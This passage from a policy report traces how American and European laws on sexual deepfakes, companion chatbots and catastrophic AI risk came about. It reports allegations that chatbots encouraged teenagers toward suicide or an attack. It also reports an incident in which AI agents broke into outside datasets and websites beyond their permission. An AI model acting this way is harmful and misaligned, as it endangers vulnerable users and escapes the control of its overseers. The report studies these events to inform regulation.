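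Six per cent is roughly one or two teenagers in every classroom. The harm to each is harder to measure. Victims describe shame, missed school and fear that the picture will resurface, but hardly any researchers have tracked them over several years. No regular survey counts cases before and after the new laws, and without one it will be difficult to tell whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act has worked.

### The parents' lawsuits

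In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself after months of intimate conversation with a Character.AI companion chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia of Florida, sued the company that October, arguing that it had sold a defective product to children. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead.

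In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had made itself their son's "only confidant" and helped him plan his death, according to *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight. Within days, OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers, which Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* describes as a possible attempt to ward off regulation. Reuters had just reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta blamed erroneous notes in the rules document.

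On 16 September, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Six weeks later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused either boy's death. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. More suits have followed. The newest one described in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) was filed by a father who alleged that Google's Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. Each complaint gives one side of the story and quotes selected parts of very long conversations. But without the suits, those conversations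 would have stayed private and lawmakers could not have read them.

### California

California's SB 243 was already advancing through the legislature before the Raine case, which is often given as the reason for it. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, after Garcia's suit. Months before the Raines sued, it passed the state senate by 28 votes to 4, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. New York had enacted a narrower law on AI companions even earlier, in its budget that May.

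Legislators weakened the bill as it advanced. They removed a requirement for outside audits and a ban on operators using unpredictable rewards to keep people talking, and two important supporters, Common Sense Media and California's paediatricians, withdrew their backing. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 kept the reminders, the crisis procedure and the right to sue.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the LEAD for Kids Act. It would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, sexual conversation and several other things. Newsom said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. This was a reasonable reading, since no company can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful sentence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, complained of unusually heavy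 lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each disclosed spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of the year, although that covered many other bills too.

Common Sense Media then proposed putting the stricter rules to voters. OpenAI filed a rival ballot measure in December, and in January 2026 the two merged their proposals, with OpenAI promising $10 million for the campaign. The merger made OpenAI, which grieving parents were suing, joint author of the state's main proposal for protecting children from its product. The two soon pursued legislation instead of a ballot measure.

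### What the laws require

High-profile incidents made chatbots one of the most active areas of state technology policy, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted chatbot laws by May, helped by the Trump administration's request that Congress leave state child-safety rules alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Their main requirements fall under five headings.

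- Disclosure: the operator must tell users that they are talking to a machine. New York and Washington require a reminder every three hours in a long conversation.
- Self-harm protocols: the operator must try to recognise suicidal talk, avoid encouraging it and point the user to help. Some bills also make companies report to the state how often they referred users to crisis services.
- Age checks: many bills apply the rules for children only when a company knows that the user is a child. Others require it to find out.
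- Limits on romantic role play: several states forbid chatbots to simulate a romance with a minor or to produce sexual content for one.
- Audits: a few bills call for risk assessments or independent audits. This is the least common of the five, and the only one designed to catch a fault before a child meets it.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is among the strictest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* that a chatbot may not tell anyone under 18 that it is alive or has human emotions, ask them unprompted emotional questions, or encourage them to keep secrets from their parents. Companies must verify ages, offer a method that doesn't depend only on a government ID, and delete the data afterwards. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could order a company to destroy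 AI models trained on unlawfully collected data. Hochul cited Adam Raine, whose parents had campaigned for the law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The ban also covers users whose age a company has not checked, so adults who refuse to prove their age will get the children's version.

### Congress

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026 to send the GUARD Act to the full Senate, with bereaved parents in the room, according to Medill, Northwestern University's student news service. The bill would require every chatbot provider to check users' ages and would make it a crime to offer a chatbot that solicits minors to harm themselves. The law firm Covington notes that the criminal provision covers companies that know of the danger or recklessly disregard it.

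The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz, would instead rely on parents, who could set time limits, switch off notifications and read their children's conversations. It cleared committee unanimously on 5 August, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. By then the House had passed its own package, the KIDS Act, which includes parental controls for chatbots. The vote was 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

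None of these had become law by the end of November. Both parties and both chambers want to protect children from chatbots, but disagreement about how much to demand of companies has kept the proposals from passing. That disagreement is part of an older dispute over social media. In Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*, Senator Marsha Blackburn calls the House's version of her social media bill "toothless" and says the Senate will not accept it.

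### Who wrote the chatbot bills

If organised interests drive a panic, the resulting law should look like something the winning group wanted. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* offers a way to test this. In March 2026 it compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho with a law that Oregon had just passed. The six were close copies of Oregon's, but with similar changes:

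- Five of them exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could let out Google and Meta.
- All six restricted lawsuits by users, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general.
- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. Arizona's rules, for example, covered only "an account holder who is a minor", and many children use chatbots without an account.

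Google supported the bills in three of the states, and its representative suggested wording changes at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about who had drafted the bills. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, had not seen any model bill but said Google was consistent about what it wanted.

Similar wording proves little by itself, since legislators often copy each other. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) reports that Democrats in several states swap AI bill language in a private group chat. Beller's *Regulating AI in the States* (2025) explains that Public Citizen, a consumer group, has also worked with lawmakers in nearly every state on bills about deepfakes and AI companions. The changes the bills share are stronger evidence. It would be odd for six sets of legislators to depart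 from Oregon's text in the same three places, each time to the benefit of large companies, without someone suggesting it. That makes coordination likely and Google's involvement in it plausible, but it doesn't establish that Google wrote the bills.

The account is less able to explain why these laws exist. There is little sign that Google asked for a chatbot law before the lawsuits, and industry groups have opposed several. In *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that also represents Google, complained of "prescriptive federal mandates" the day before the committee approved the bills. But EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that at the same session senators removed individuals' right to sue from a third bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act. The companies seem unable to stop legislators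 from responding to teenagers' deaths, but they have had more success in deciding who can sue them, an issue few voters follow.

### How much harm chatbots do

Nobody has a reliable count of suicides to which a chatbot contributed. Even a careful coroner would struggle to produce one, because many of the dead were already in distress and chatbot companies hold most of the records.

Use is better documented. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an advocacy group's case for stricter rules, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 86 per cent of American children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI, and 24 per cent did so daily. The group infers that the scale of potential harm is massive. The survey supports this only as a claim about potential harm, because most of these children are probably asking for help with homework.

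OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. But roughly one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in any year, so a service of that size will have many such users whatever it does. The figure is a good reason to have a crisis protocol, but it doesn't measure whether the conversations left people better or worse off.

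Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that about 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those thought it had helped. The survey didn't measure whether the chatbots were safe, and it couldn't include young people who had died. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Most of the laws are about teenagers who use companion chatbots for romance, and no comparable trial has followed them.

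### The argument over remedies

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns lawmakers against "moral panic" and argues that they are reusing social media rules that did not work. The report comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and shootings show a clear need for regulation, and wants companies to deal properly with children's suicidal conversations, but opposes age checks for everyone, time limits and bans. Ambrose instead proposes a setting on phones and computers that lets a parent mark the user as a child. Each app would then receive that signal without collecting anyone's ID.

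This would be less intrusive than New York's law, but it would protect only the children whose parents turn it on. Parents may not know to do that if their teenager has hidden a companion chatbot from them.

EFF's objection is about privacy and families. Its analyst Joe Mullin argues that a law punishing companies for what they know about a child's age will push them to demand identification or scan faces, even if it never mentions age checks. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls the bill's parental controls a one-size-fits-all mandate. Parents' power to read a child's conversations is the hardest part to defend. It might have saved a boy like Adam Raine, but it might also stop a girl from asking a chatbot what to do about violence at home.

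Supporters reply that voluntary measures are too easy to abandon and too often fail. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to an October 2026 test by Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens, a product OpenAI had designed to be safer, did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group wants a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, test for it before release and publish the results. Its best evidence may be Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy in October. Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million. People who are harmed gain little from a right to sue a company that has no money left, so there is a good case for rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

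Virginia took longer over the question. Two bills on companion chatbots and minors failed there in 2026, and legislators sent them to the General Assembly's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which has two full-time staff. Its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, discusses the resulting study in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026). The title summarizes the argument for acting now, which is that a legislature can respond to risks it observes before it knows how common they are. That argument is fair for rules that impose little burden, such as crisis protocols. A ban on companions for every minor needs stronger evidence, because all of them would lose access.

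### Testing the two cases

| Criterion | Sexual deepfakes | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Met: the school, Swift and Grok cases all led to bills or investigations | Met: about 126 bills in 37 states in one year |
| Hostility | Met: aimed at boys, app makers and xAI | Met: aimed at companies and at the chatbots themselves |
| Consensus | Met: 409 votes to 2 | Met for the danger, not for the remedy |
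| Disproportionality | Mostly not met | Unknown |
| Volatility | Partly met | Too early to judge |

Hostility toward chatbots and sexual deepfakes took different forms. Hawley told the Judiciary Committee that chatbots were grooming children and driving them to suicide, which attributes a predator's motives to a program. Critics of sexual deepfakes didn't need to invent a motive, because people make the deepfakes.

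The two cases differ most in disproportionality. The TAKE IT DOWN Act rested on the claim that people were making sexual images of girls without their consent and that platforms were slow to remove them. Surveys and victims' accounts support this claim, and the Act's main remedy burdens few innocent people, apart from those whose lawful posts are deleted by overcautious platforms. For chatbots, some of the rhetoric goes beyond the evidence. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office, refers to children who died or hurt themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots", as though a court had found this. But nobody has measured the harm, so it could still be as large as Hawley fears.

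Alarm over sexual deepfakes has peaked at least three times, in late 2023, January 2024 and January 2026, and teenagers kept using the apps that make them in between. Alarm over companion chatbots has been rising since autumn 2025. If it fades, enforcement will weaken first for the laws that only an attorney general can enforce. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which favours stricter rules, told Transformer that attorney general's offices often have to ask their legislatures for enforcement money.

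## How catastrophic AI risk came to be regulated

Laws on catastrophic AI risk began with scientists and executives warning about things that had not happened, whereas the laws on companion chatbots began with bereaved parents. Catastrophic risk means the possibility of mass death, loss of human control over AI or comparable damage. The European Union and three American states had already passed laws on it by the time public alarm surged in September 2026.

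### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement didn't ask for any specific action, which must have made it easier to sign. It also let politicians raise the subject without sounding eccentric.

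That October, President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. Two days later, ministers and executives met for a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them.

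When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, but state legislators kept its 10²⁶ figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces much of what became law to earlier voluntary promises and to the small circle of experts and companies that worked on them.

### Europe's rules for the largest models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, when most discussion was about uses such as hiring and policing. ChatGPT arrived while legislators were still negotiating, and they added rules for general-purpose models like the ones behind it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for those models. The negotiators compromised that December. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train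 it, and the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code of practice. Companies objected that the code's requirement for outside evaluation went beyond the Act, while Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The final code keeps the requirement but exempts a company if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

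Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that none of the three American state laws grants. Legislators acted because a new product had appeared during their negotiations and well-known scientists were warning them about its successors, not because there had been an accident.

### California's first attempt

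Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of certain kinds of damage above $500 million. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

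To get the bill through the legislature, Wiener dropped several provisions in August, including a proposed state agency, criminal penalties for false statements to that agency, and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it.

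Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of measuring danger by size, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason for the veto. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a revenue test that spared smaller developers most of its duties.

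### What California and New York kept

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from academic experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state require more disclosure from companies, protect whistleblowers and encourage independent evaluation. Wiener based SB 53 on similar ideas, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and a report with each new model. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Legislators added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, so developers only have to disclose whether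 they used an outside evaluator. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw a wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

New York came closer to a prohibition. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in December after legislators promised to amend it early the next year. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban, adopted California's thresholds, cut the maximum fines by 90% and created an office to oversee developers.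 The bill had already lost its provisions for outside audits and whistleblower protections. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the state house unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 and said Congress and the president should have passed something similar.

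The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's act but adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor can read the unredacted safety documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must receive the same fee whatever the findings. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but does not certify that a model is safe.

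The Illinois General Assembly also had before it the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a rival to SB 315 with a confusingly similar name. Unlike SB 315, it would have freed developers from liability for a catastrophe they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol.

| Law | Threshold | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Dropped on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
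| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Safety protocol, audits, shutdown ability, no unreasonably risky release | 10 per cent of the cost of training computing, then 30 per cent | State agency, suits before harm, then everything |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Outside audits |
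| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | As in California | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Ban on risky releases, audits, whistleblower protections, larger fines |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits survived to the final text |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Outside evaluation in every case |

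The European Union could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue up to $300 million, while Illinois could fine it no more than $1 million for a first violation. The European threshold also covers more models. Using estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above 10²⁵. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers often don't disclose how many operations they used.

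In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because it holds developers to their own safety commitments. Illinois, for example, can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising little, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that state laws make developers report an incident but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep, and they give regulators no right to that evidence.

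### Washington in 2026

The second Trump administration at first tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court.

The administration became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Mythos, that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the government was considering an order requiring companies to prove such models safe before releasing them. The order that Trump signed in June created voluntary reviews instead. Ten days later, however, the government used its existing legal powers to issue an export control directive that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos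 or another Anthropic model, Fable.

The first serious proposal in Congress was close to a federal version of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It used the states' $500 million revenue test and their definition of catastrophic risk, and set penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups objected at once, and that one of their leaders called this preemption of state law a "generational mistake".

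In July the two sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately, as the FRONTIER Act. Its main addition to the state model would require the largest developers to hire outside auditors licensed by the Commerce Department (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill in the Senate, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in court, and the bill would have overridden state laws. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported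 that a bill might appear within a week. By the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

The most sweeping bill of the autumn came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that show listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in the title of a November article that the ban would criminalise today's AI. This is a real drafting problem, because legislators who want to stop a system before it exists have to define its precursors, and some of those may already be on sale. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

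Trump's position kept changing. In September he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but in October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The same month, the White House and several companies published a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. In early November, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026), Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

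In practice, officials were stricter than that sounds. By early December the force had given developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggest in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, a licensing bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would in effect formalise the administration's existing practice.

Schiff's bill is one of three before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is another, though Obernolte has not formally joined it. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican sponsor. It would put government testers inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders, and let officials limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Its main provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues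 consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI development.

None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws. The leading House proposal in June would have preempted state laws for three years and given the federal government no power to block a release. The summer's incidents, the September warnings and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may each have contributed to the change, but they came too close together to separate their effects. Congress had passed none of the bills by 5 December.

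### Did the 2026 incidents act as focusing events?

Mythos is a poor fit for Birkland's idea of a focusing event. Anthropic chose when to announce the model and had already restricted access to it, so the announcement described a capability rather than a disaster. The White House still responded within weeks, probably because security officials could picture exactly how a hostile government would use the model.

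The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents got into datasets on Hugging Face, is a better fit. In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" breaking into public websites when they pressed for a vote on their bill for federal testing. They had introduced the bill a year earlier, so the incidents gave them a new argument for an existing proposal. *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026) reports that policy leaders in California, Illinois and New York also responded to the agent incidents, calling for independent checks on safety promises and for development timelines negotiated with policymakers.

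But the rush in Congress came in September, not July. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, dates it to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with their fears. Their warnings seem to have caused the alarm, and the incidents made it harder to dismiss. The warnings don't fully explain the rush, however, since a Senate bill that was nearly ready on 10 September must have been in preparation for some time. The alarm did not lead to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and let the House leave for a six-week recess.

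The cryptographic findings are the weakest candidate so far for a focusing event. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of sensitive networks to move faster to newer encryption standards. The warning followed disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Hashim and colleagues. In a joint statement, the two companies said that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government first and were withholding the details. Officials therefore had time to settle on a response before the public heard anything, which they usually don't have in a focusing event. Their response was to replace the vulnerable algorithms, which did not require a new AI law. The findings also came too late to explain the SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act, which appeared in the same week as the agency's warning, though they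 may still help one of those bills pass.

### Why so few of the rules forbid anything

Supporters of disclosure justify it by pointing to uncertainty. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may lock in a useless rule, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious danger. Disclosure lets a legislature act now and collect evidence for a better rule later. This reasoning explains the incident reports and published frameworks, but not why New York cut the fines or dropped protection for whistleblowers, who are a source of that evidence.

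Industry pressure explains those changes better. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while laws that matched what companies were already doing passed. A developer that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework lost little when California made publication compulsory. Almost every provision that was dropped, from the shutdown requirement to New York's ban, would have forced companies to do something new or pay much larger penalties. Illinois fits this explanation less well, because its audits were new and two of the leading companies supported them. One guess is that they expected audits to become normal anyway and preferred a rule that also bound their competitors.

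The state laws are alike because states imitated one another. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks California, New York and Illinois coordinated theirs intentionally, and *AI Policy Contagion*, from the free-market R Street Institute, criticizes the same spread. States also had a defensive reason to keep their laws similar, since the administration's best argument for preemption was that companies faced a confusing patchwork. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, still makes that complaint about AI laws in general. It is less persuasive for frontier models, where Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized". But imitation can't explain why California chose disclosure in the first place.

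Legislators also had no victims to answer to. A ban gives angry voters a visible response, and hardly any voters were angry about frontier models when SB 53 passed. The main American prohibition of 2026, the export directive on Mythos and Fable, came from officials who faced a specific danger and had a long-standing power to use against it. Anthropic's money and lobbyists did not prevent the directive, which counts against the idea that companies always get the rules they want, although the administration's dislike of the company may have played a part.

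The bills now before Congress should help distinguish between these explanations. GovAI notes that risks which were hypothetical when California legislated are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. If uncertainty was the main obstacle, a power to block releases should now have a much better chance of passing. If lobbying was, that power will probably be reduced to a reporting duty before the final vote, as it was in New York. A veto would spoil the comparison, and Londono, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), warns the incoming Congress that any bill will have to survive a veto.

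## Whether AI law favours vivid harms over catastrophic ones

In the first half of 2026, American states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, while only one state, Illinois, passed a new safety bill for frontier models. Legislators pass more laws about vivid harms than about catastrophic risk, but a raw count exaggerates the difference, and vividness is one of several possible reasons for it.

### The counts

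MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 99 the year before. Its review of the year, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, classes 67 of the 144 laws as restrictions on deepfakes. Another MultiState article, *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*, counts 301 deepfake bills and reports that most of the deepfake laws concern sexual deepfakes. Between a fifth and a quarter of deepfake bills therefore passed, compared with about one in twelve other AI bills.

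In *The State of State AI*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) counted 210 bills that year, about 9 per cent of which passed. Chatbot bills made up 3.8 per cent of the total, frontier model bills 2.9 per cent, and AI safety bills, which were counted separately, 5.4 per cent. Bills on high-stakes automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, made up 11.7 per cent, more than any other group aimed mainly at companies. The forum's later list of enacted laws, *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), shows that five states passed chatbot laws in 2025 and two passed frontier model laws.

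The fullest count for 2026 is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Brennen (2026), director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy. States had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, slightly fewer than the 121 a year earlier. Of more than 100 companion chatbot bills, 14 became law. Only a handful of states considered a frontier AI bill. Illinois had passed one, but the governor did not sign it until later in July, after the count.

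These figures suggest that most of the gap arises before anyone votes. By July, fewer than one in seven chatbot bills had passed, compared with one of a handful of frontier bills, so a frontier bill doesn't have clearly worse odds than a chatbot bill once introduced. The 2025 figures point the same way, since 2.9 per cent of 210 is about six bills and two frontier laws came out of that year. The numbers are tiny, and the bills that passed had lost a good deal of their content by then. But if the figures are roughly right, the main puzzle is why so few legislators write bills on catastrophic risk.

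The number of laws on vivid harms grew again in the autumn. New York passed its strict chatbot law in October, and California enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to Jones's 1 December summary of CCIA's year-end review. Jones reports that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 introduced AI bills, but gives no total. The New York University centre usually publishes its full-year count in December.

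### Why the trackers disagree

For 2025, MultiState counted 144 AI laws and the New York University centre counted 159. The Future of Privacy Forum found only 27 state laws in the three years from 2023 to 2025. The counts differ mainly because the groups define an AI law differently. MultiState includes self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and money for AI education. The forum focuses on what companies must do, so it leaves out changes to criminal codes, which include most deepfake laws. Deepfakes therefore account for nearly half of AI laws on MultiState's count and almost none on the forum's. The forum's chart of laws from those three years, *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), lists only one law under synthetic content, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act.

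Totals also depend on the dates covered and on small counting rules. Brennen found 28 data centre laws by 1 July 2026, while Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found 47 measures by the end of that month. Bernard included resolutions and, for some states, counted from the beginning of 2025. The ratio of one tracker's deepfake total to another's frontier total therefore means very little.

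### What a count leaves out

A count of AI laws gives the same weight to a law that sets up a study committee, one that imposes a prison sentence, and one that weakens an earlier law. *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, found that 110 of that year's first 136 laws imposed no duties on private companies that build or use AI. One Utah law, for example, mostly clarifies that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Tennessee passed two laws on chatbots in 2026. One ordered a study. The other made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI for certain purposes, including providing emotional support, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, a lobby group for startups.

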